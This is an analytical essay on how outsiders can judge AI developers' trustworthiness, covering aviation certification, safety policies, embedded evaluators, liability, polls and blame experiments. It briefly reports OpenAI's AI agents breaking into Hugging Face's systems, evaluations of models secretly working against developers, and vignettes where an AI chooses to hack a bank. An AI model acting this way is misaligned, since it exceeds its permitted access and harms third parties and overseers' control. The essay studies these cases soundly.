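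The FAA restored Boeing's authority in stages. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months the two had reached comparable findings on production quality, and the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. The FAA still inspects and audits production. It also assesses Boeing's safety culture, including whether employees can report problems without fear of retribution.

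The alternate weeks gave the FAA a direct comparison between Boeing's judgement and its own, which it had lacked in 2016. The comparison has limits, since Boeing had strong reason to be careful while it lasted. It also showed only that Boeing can check whether an aircraft left the factory in good order. As the trade publication Airways points out, the 2026 decision concerns individual aircraft, not the approval of designs. The fault that mattered in the crashes, MCAS, was in the design, so every MAX built correctly to that design had it.

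### Why most airliners are reliable anyway

In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) tries to explain why airliners crash so rarely if tests are so uncertain. The FAA expects each safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion hours between failures. Testing one system for that long would take over 114,000 years.

Engineers therefore test components and calculate the rest. Suppose an aircraft has two copies of a component, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a given period. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But failures are often connected. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so an aircraft that hits one with its left engine is more likely to hit another with its right. A small mistake about such connections can make the calculation wrong by a huge factor.

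Yet most airliners have turned out to be about as reliable as the FAA predicted. Downer's explanation is that regulators really base their predictions on how earlier aircraft performed, not on the tests. They satisfy themselves that the new aircraft differs only slightly from earlier ones and expect similar results. This works because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for years and manufacturers change their designs slowly. Manufacturers adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

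Investigators learn from accidents. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that cracks were starting at the corners of the square windows, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed. Later airliners have rounded windows. Such a specific lesson is useful only while new aircraft resemble old ones.

Downer uses Concorde to show how hard it is to judge the safety of a new design that has flown little. The supersonic airliner had a new wing shape, new materials and an unusually high cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years. The one fatal crash, in 2000, gave Concorde a much worse safety record than conventional airliners. One crash is weak evidence of the true risk, but that supports Downer's point, because Concorde never flew enough for anyone to know how safe it was. He thinks nuclear reactors have the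 same problem, since there were only about 400 in 2011 and their designs varied widely.

Under this later argument, outsiders can judge a machine without judging its makers. If thousands of similar machines have run for years, anyone with the records can count the failures. But someone still has to decide whether the next machine is similar enough for those records to apply, and the maker usually knows best. The 737 MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The long, impressive record of earlier 737s did not show what MCAS would do.

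For technologies that change quickly, whether inspectors can judge the machine alone depends a good deal on how rare the important failures are. A hospital can measure how well the Deterioration Index ranks its patients because patients get worse often enough to test the rankings. Judging rare failures takes much more evidence. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, an inspector needs to see about three million uses without a failure.

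A popular AI assistant could reach that number quickly, but the calculation assumes that someone would notice each failure and that future uses will resemble past ones. A major update can undermine the second assumption, as MCAS did for the 737. If a developer releases such updates every few months, its system may never have the kind of record that made airliners predictable. Outsiders then have to rely more on tests and on the people who design them and decide which results to disclose.

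## What counts as evidence that an AI developer is trustworthy

People who cannot judge an AI system by inspecting it need evidence that its developer is careful, meaning that the developer tests its systems thoroughly, fixes the faults it finds and reports the results honestly. A developer's claim to do these things is not evidence by itself, because a careless developer will usually claim the same. Evidence is stronger the harder it would be for a careless developer to produce.

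Much of the current work on evidence that an AI developer is trustworthy follows *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues. The paper argues that ethical principles are not enough for outsiders to hold a developer accountable, and that developers should make claims other people can verify. Its proposals include outside audits, payments to people who find flaws, and shared records of incidents.

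A sacrifice is weak evidence that a developer is trustworthy if an untrustworthy developer would have made it too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi discusses a list of sacrifices that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave in defence of the company's record, including delaying the Mythos model and supporting US export controls. Amodei acknowledged that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for each. An American developer that cared nothing for safety might well support export controls, because they hold back Chinese competitors. It would have less reason to delay a model it could sell.

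### Promises

Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to protect their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. For protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

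A score of zero means that a company published nothing that met the rubric. The company might still have excellent security and withhold the details to keep them from thieves. A high score shows that a company wrote about its practices, which a careless company can also do. The scores are better evidence of whether outsiders can check a company's commitments than of whether the company keeps them.

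Other researchers have graded developers' promises. Many developers publish a *frontier safety framework*, a policy on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks did not specify what capabilities would make the company pause development, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its promise.

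A company can also rewrite a precise promise before it falls due. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels and requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous ones. It promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3. By then the policy set general capability thresholds for level 4 but lacked the detailed tests for warning signs promised in 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The main version history did not mention that the promise had been removed, but a marked-up copy on the same page showed the removal.

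Anthropic loosened the policy again in 2026. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the third version abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, accepts that the company has moved away from "hard commitments". It adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. OpenAI's equivalent policy has contained a similar warning since April 2025.

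These revisions are not strong evidence that Anthropic is careless. Competition puts pressure on careful developers too, and it is more honest to withdraw a promise than to leave it in place without expecting to honour it. Anthropic also published the old versions, which let a journalist notice the change. But anyone who took the 2023 promise as proof of what Anthropic would do under pressure gave it too much weight, because a careless company could have made the same promise and revised it in the same way.

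### Disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main models, including the training data, the computing power and the effects on users. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported that the average score had fallen to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and companies added to the index. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release.

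One indicator is whether a developer discloses which of seven methods it uses to acquire data, such as crawling the web, licensing data or generating it with other models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* notes that OpenAI described some methods but did not make clear exactly which it used. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* credits Anthropic with explaining how its web crawler works and how website owners can block it. The crawler identifies itself, so owners can check Anthropic's account against their own visitor records. This makes the crawler disclosure better evidence than a statement about licensed data, which only Anthropic and the sellers can check.

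Naming other parties can have the same effect, because they could contradict a false claim. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and independent groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its models. It also said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates.

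Test results are harder to check, because readers need to know how the developer ran the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers would explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. Under this standard, a developer that ran a weak test would have to describe the weakness or lie about it.

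A disclosure can be accurate and still mislead. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of using AI to speed up AI research, which put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read both versions. It calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion, which readers could not have reached from the public report alone,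 that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

### One favourable report out of three

The value of an outside evaluation depends on what the developer could have hidden. Suppose that before seeing any report, an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer is careful. Suppose also that a careful developer gets a favourable report 90% of the time, and a careless one 30% of the time. The developer commissions one report and has to publish it, and the report is favourable.

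The chance that a developer is careful and gets a favourable report is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The chance that it is careless and gets one is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. After a favourable report, the chance that the developer is careful is therefore 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%.

Now suppose the developer commissions three independent reports and publishes only a favourable one. A careful developer will almost always have one to publish, since the chance of three bad reports is 0.1³, or 0.001. But a careless developer will have one about 66% of the time, because 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. The published report therefore raises the chance that the developer is careful only to 0.599 / (0.599 + 0.263), or about 70%. An observer who does not know about the other two reports will think it is 82%.

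If the developer had to publish all three reports, the public would learn much more:

| What the public sees | Chance that the developer is careful |
|---|---|
| No report yet | 60% |
| The only report, favourable | 82% |
| One favourable report that the developer picked from three | 70% |
| All three reports, all favourable | 98% |
| All three reports, two favourable | 66% |
| All three reports, one favourable | 8% |

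The developer's single favourable report could come from any of the last three rows. The 98% also depends on the evaluators making their mistakes independently. If all three work from the same incomplete data, they may miss the same problem. If they would always agree, three favourable reports are no stronger evidence than one.

A developer can get a similar result by choosing a lenient evaluator. If the evaluator would approve a careless developer 60% of the time instead of 30%, one favourable report raises the chance that the developer is careful to only 69%, even though the developer has hidden nothing. So the public needs to know who chose the evaluator as well as how many evaluations took place.

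### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei promised such access to evaluators who would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, that July.

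Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe the terms. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, and the research lab Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

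| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
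| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI approves in advance; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others | Researchers who can provide context |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff tell it | Transluce has editorial control but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
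| Redaction | Narrow categories, agreed in advance; METR can object in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can disclose any meaningful effect on its conclusions |

OpenAI's terms also allow for a disclosure period that delays publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI had asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors published them. Security researchers commonly give companies this time because publishing a flaw early can help attackers. A delay is harder to justify for a finding about the company's conduct, which gives attackers nothing to exploit.

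The access OpenAI gives assessors is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said evaluators also need to talk with staff to learn what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

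The two programmes also examine different things. METR can report on Anthropic's practices and incidents, so it is judging the company as well as its models. At OpenAI, Apollo is examining whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, METR is looking for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults during training. These projects could uncover serious problems, but as thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is what an outsider most needs to know about a developer.

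The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a significant gap, because a company's most capable models are often unreleased. Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will read them, but the public will have to trust the committee to act.

Anthropic's terms for METR are better, but most of its evaluators do not have them. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the two higher tiers can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. This is a reasonable way to catch early errors, but it makes a favourable report from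 a new evaluator weaker evidence than the same report from METR.

The better terms came after pressure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Three days later, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

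### Can evaluators criticise a company they depend on?

METR cannot require Anthropic to give it access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR is also small, and by its own account some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and the regulator that employs them has legal powers over the bank.

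Some evaluators also depend on developers for money. The AI business of Accenture, a consulting company, will evaluate Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. An unfavourable report could therefore hurt a company that Accenture relies on as both a supplier and a source of income. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better, but notes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding such work. METR, by contrast, takes donations and no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

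Most embedded evaluators can publish their conclusions, unlike the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, but they may lack the time to find anything. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how three researchers, two from METR, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had six days on site in total and so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than that of human researchers.

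METR's published reviews are the best evidence in favour of dependent evaluators. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review alongside the original, listed the differences between them, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the report. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. METR kept its access after the first criticism, and Anthropic later expanded it.

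That record makes METR's favourable findings more credible, because it shows that METR does not approve everything. But in both of the November findings, METR accepted that the current risk was low, so Anthropic could easily tolerate the criticism. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator's report would force a company to withdraw a profitable model.

Redactions are a further problem because they can remove the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion itself. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not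 discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to speed up, and so increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a real difficulty, but a careless developer with something to hide might make the same choice as a careful one. Outsiders can therefore learn little about Anthropic from the redactions, and have to depend more on METR's judgement.

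A partial solution is to let a second evaluator, ideally one the developer did not choose, see the unredacted evidence. If the two evaluators disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence was open to interpretation without seeing it. Evaluators could also announce each assessment before it begins, as Transluce has done. A developer that suppressed an unfavourable report would then have to explain why it was not published.

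### Liability

A promise is better evidence when breaking it costs money. A warranty costs a manufacturer more if its appliances are unreliable, so a generous warranty is a sign of quality. An AI developer that agreed to compensate hospitals for its model's errors would give the same kind of evidence. The hospital would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the developer would need enough money or insurance to pay.

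Accepting liability doesn't show that a developer is careful when the law imposes the same liability on every developer, but the liability can make their statements more reliable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is little for companies that hope to be valued at a trillion dollars, so public embarrassment may matter more to them than the fine.

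Developers can respond by promising less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the California law and the EU's AI Act in mind, covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers models in internal use only in some cases, in connection with the risk that they get around human oversight. Calvin makes a similar criticism of Anthropic, saying that it wrote a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, Anthropic's enforceable promises are narrower than its voluntary ones, and an outsider should give more weight to the enforceable ones and look carefully at what they leave out.

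Lawsuits can also produce evidence that the developer did not select. Courts can order a company to hand over internal messages and test results, much as congressional investigators obtained Boeing's. It is very hard for a careless developer to make such records look good afterward. But they usually emerge only after someone has been harmed, too late for the people who had to decide whether to rely on the system.

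Anthropic has proposed giving evaluators' findings legal force. In a statement included in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team describes a draft bill that the company shared with congressional offices. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. Critics object to other parts of the draft, especially those that would override state laws. Because an unfavourable assessment could lead a court to block a release, developers would have even more reason to look for lenient evaluators, so the rule would work much better if someone else chose the evaluators.

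## Whom people trust and whom they blame

Most people form opinions about AI without ever reading an evaluator's report on a developer. Pollsters can ask them separately about the technology, the companies that make it and the governments that regulate it. Researchers have also run experiments on whom people blame when an AI system causes harm, and on whether one system's failure damages trust in others.

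### The technology, its makers and its regulators

Americans are using AI more without gaining confidence in the companies behind it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults. Chatbot use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly stayed at 59%. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%.

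That small rise combines two larger changes in opposite directions. Among Democrats, lack of confidence in government regulation rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. A Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the two surveys. Both groups live under the same federal rules, so many people were probably judging who runs the government as well as how it regulates AI. Many Americans do not seem to expect AI regulation to bind companies whoever is in office, which is part of the institutional view's reason for trusting rules.

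People can want AI regulated without trusting the regulator. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) describes a poll of 1,566 registered voters, in which 58% wanted more federal regulation of AI and 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. Younger people were split over who should regulate it. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* reports a poll of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 40% wanted the federal government to set the rules, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and only 8% wanted no regulation.

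Trust in a company also varies with what the company is doing. In the Veleonis poll, 54% of voters named Google as the company they trusted most for online search, but only 10% named it as the one they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. That 10% was still the highest score of the eight companies, and 59% of voters chose none of them or were unsure. Lee and See call this variation specificity, and it is sensible because a good search engine is weak evidence of careful AI development.

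Trust varies widely between countries. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) summarises the latest Trust Barometer, an annual survey by the public relations company Edelman. Trust in technology companies fell by 3 percentage points worldwide, but trust in nearly every other institution fell too, so AI may have had little to do with it. Trust in technology companies was about 30 points lower in the US than in China, and the gap was wider for AI companies. Jones attributes China's high scores partly to tight control of information.

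*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) examines whether trust in the Chinese government carries over to Chinese AI. Its 405 respondents in China, who had all used both domestic and foreign AI products, rated ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek on five-point scales. DeepSeek scored slightly higher for competence and reliability (3.58 against 3.50) and had a clearer lead in *affective trust* (3.44 against 3.18), which includes being willing to share one's feelings with the model and expecting it to offer support.

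DeepSeek's lead was larger among people who trusted the government to handle AI well. When trust in the government was low, affective trust was 3.20 for DeepSeek and 3.11 for ChatGPT. When it was high, the scores were 3.68 and 3.25. But trust in ChatGPT also rose with trust in the government, even though China restricts access to it. Some participants may be readier than others to trust anything, or to agree with survey statements. The larger rise for DeepSeek is harder to explain that way, and it fits the institutional view. The sample was young and included many students, so it does not represent China as a whole well.

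*User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,259 users of AI or other smart technology in autumn 2024. They rated their trust in AI in general, in companies that develop it and in social media giants on a scale from 1 to 7. In every country, the average scores for AI and for the companies developing it were within 0.2 points of each other. In the US, the average was 3.42 for AI and 3.44 for the companies. People may judge the technology by the companies or the companies by the technology, or they may not think much about the difference.

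Trust in AI and trust in AI companies still seem to have partly different sources. In all 12 countries, people trusted AI more if they had positive attitudes towards it and felt that technology connected them with people who mattered to them. Together with other personal characteristics, these factors accounted for about 50% of the variation in Americans' trust in AI, but only 34% of the variation in their trust in AI companies. They accounted for less of the variation in trust in companies in every other country too. Trust in companies therefore probably also depends on other things, which could include how the companies behave.

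Tampere University's press release, *Relatedness and positive attitudes drive trust in AI and its developers* (2026), overstates the study's findings. A one-time survey cannot show that feeling connected "drives" trust, because people who already trust AI may use it in ways that make them feel connected. The press release also says that improving technical performance is not enough to foster trust, but Cvetkovic and colleagues did not measure how well any AI system performed. Their "competence" scale measured users' confidence in their own abilities.

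### Why use is a poor measure of trust

People use AI for many reasons besides trusting it. Some need it for their jobs, and 38% of employed Americans in the Pew survey used chatbots for work tasks. Others encounter it without asking for it. In the same survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. Counting users also leaves out patients and other people affected by decisions made with AI, who may never use an AI system themselves.

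People who use AI often are more likely to trust it. In a November 2025 poll of 1,090 US adults, half had at least some trust in information from AI, though only 5% had a lot (NORC, *AI Adoption Report*, 2026). The share with at least some trust was 80% among people who used AI daily in their personal lives and 20% among those who never did.

NORC suggests that use and trust reinforce each other. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if trusting people were more likely to take up AI, or if people who disliked AI gave it up. There are signs that the latter happens in Britain, where YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people had a negative opinion of AI companies. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* breaks down the results by how often people use AI. The companies were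 unpopular with 34% of daily users and 76% of non-users, which TechRadar takes as a sign that exposure improves opinions. But they were also unpopular with 69% of former users, who had been exposed to AI too. As disappointed people leave, the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody has changed their mind.

Younger Americans show most clearly that people can use AI without approving of it. In the Pew survey, adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT. Yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over.

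People's stated trust in AI may not predict how they behave. *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* found that stated trust correlated strongly with positive attitudes towards AI, but not significantly with how much the ChatGPT label affected participants' acceptance of an answer. The analysis was exploratory and does not rule out a connection. But a company or regulator that wants to know whether people rely on AI too much would do better to watch them use it than to ask whether they trust it.

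### How the question changes the answer

Surveys of the same public can produce very different results. NORC and Pew each asked Americans about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, about three months apart, but gave them different answers to choose from.

| Answer | NORC, November 2025 | Pew, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better, or positive | 37% | 16% |
| Worse, or negative | 54% | 40% |
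| Not much difference | 9% | Not an option |
| Equally positive and negative | Not an option | 31% |
| Not sure | Not an option | 13% |

NORC's figures barely changed between August and November, so Americans probably did not lose half their optimism in three months. Nearly a third of Pew's respondents chose a middle answer that NORC did not offer, and many of them would presumably have picked a side without it. Depending on the poll, a campaigner could accurately say that most Americans expect AI to make society worse or that only a minority do.

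Pew reworded its question about chatbot use between 2024 and 2026, so the rise from 33% to 49% is approximate. But the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025 on a question whose wording didn't change, so chatbot use has almost certainly grown.

What people are asked to trust also matters. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) notes that survey questions can be about a technology's performance or about the intentions of the people behind it. Whether AI is good or bad for humanity is a third question. *Conditional Values* analyses answers to it from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, and finds that the best predictor of a favourable answer was general optimism about science and technology. Such optimism doesn't necessarily mean that someone would be willing to ask a chatbot about chest pain.

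Even the label for a group of companies might affect how much people say they trust it. In all 12 countries that Cvetkovic and colleagues studied, people trusted social media giants less than companies developing AI, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The survey gave Google as an example of both. This suggests that people might rate Google lower when they are thinking about social media, but the other examples were different, so this is not a clean test of wording.

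A respondent who says "I trust AI" may also mean that they trust its developer. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Jacovi and colleagues, gives the example of people who face discrimination at work. They may have more reason to trust an AI tool if the team that built it represents them. The paper counts this as trust between people "by proxy" rather than trust in AI. A survey that asks only how much people trust AI cannot distinguish between the two.

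### Where blame goes when an AI system cannot bear it

A court cannot make an AI system pay damages, so jurors who blame the system have to find someone else to hold responsible. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whom they would choose, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each participant judged two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI. The stories concerned a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The experiment had three stages:

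1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI system itself.
2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how certain legal rules turn fault into money, and divided it once more while a calculator showed what each party might pay or receive.

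At the first stage, 36% of participants assigned some of the fault to the AI system in at least one story. They did this more often when the company had also contributed to the harm, as in the stories about the manuscript (40% of answers) and the deleted data (37%). In the other two stories, the figures were 16% and 10%.

One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Bryson and Ryan worry about this reaction. Another participant gave the AI a smaller share because the AI could delete the files only if the company's settings allowed it. Participants who thought that the AI they used could plan or feel were at most slightly more likely to blame the system in the story.

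Three participants who gave the same first answer about the leaked manuscript show what could happen next.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The participant who ended with 55% for the company gave it the AI's entire share. The one who chose 47% kept the three remaining parties in the same proportions as before (40% divided by 0.85 is about 47%). The one who chose 30% blamed the company less than at first and more than doubled the victim's share. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced compensation in line with the victim's fault, the victim could claim $90,000 under the 55% answer but only $75,000 under the 30% answer. In some American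 states, a victim with any fault gets nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. How common it is depends on how much blame the company should have received. If the company should take the AI's whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If the other parties' shares should instead stay in the same proportion to one another, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%).

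The lower figure is better evidence about how people think, because someone who doesn't want to spare the company might well keep the proportions the same. The higher figure matters more to anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for its staff. Neither figure is purely an effect of removing the AI, because every participant went through the same stages and some may have changed their minds simply because they had to answer twice.

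At the third stage, learning about the legal rules rarely moved participants' answers across the thresholds that determine who pays. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest changing the law so that a victim can collect the full amount owed from any one company or user that used generative AI without reasonable care. This would help when blame shifts to a user with no money, but it would help less when blame shifts to the victim, because a court would still deduct the victim's share first.

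### Blaming the developer as well

The mock jurors had to make their answers add up to 100%, so blaming one party more meant blaming another less. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) removed this restriction. British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts and rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on blame, causal responsibility and how far it could have foreseen the harm.

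Carro and Lagnado found that participants generally put more blame on whoever chose to break the law. When a user told an AI to make money by hacking a bank, the average blame rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user asked only for money and the AI decided to hack the bank, the user's rating was 50 and the AI's was 74. When an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the bank, the person's rating was 94. Participants therefore blamed a person more than an AI for the same choice.

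Another experiment, with about 160 participants, added the system's developer to the scenario. In one version the AI again chose to hack the bank, but now the developer had not done enough safety testing, and the user had left the AI unsupervised while shopping for groceries.

| Average blame when the AI chose to hack the bank | Without the developer | With the developer |
|---|---|---|
| User | 50 | 36 |
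| AI system | 74 | 68 |
| Developer | – | 82 |

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer made people blame the user less, but not the AI. The user's blame fell by 13 points, which was only just statistically significant, and the AI's fell by 5, which was not. This is weak evidence for their conclusion, because the comparison is across separate experiments with different participants, and a direct test did not find a significant difference between the two falls. When the user had ordered the hacking, adding the developer made almost no difference to the user's blame.

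The evidence is clearer that people blamed the developer without excusing the AI. The average blame ratings add up to about 123 without the developer and 187 with it, so participants mostly added blame instead of moving it to the developer. This experiment gives little support to Ryan's worry about responsibility, since people blamed the AI heavily and the developer even more. They may have to choose between the two only when a court makes them divide a fixed amount of fault.

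Nguyen and colleagues cite a less reassuring earlier experiment, based on publicised AI failures. Describing a moral violation led people to judge the AI's actions as more wrong, but not those of the company, programmers or users. The results may differ because of how much people knew about the company. Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly what the developer had neglected to do, a detail that news reports often cannot include.

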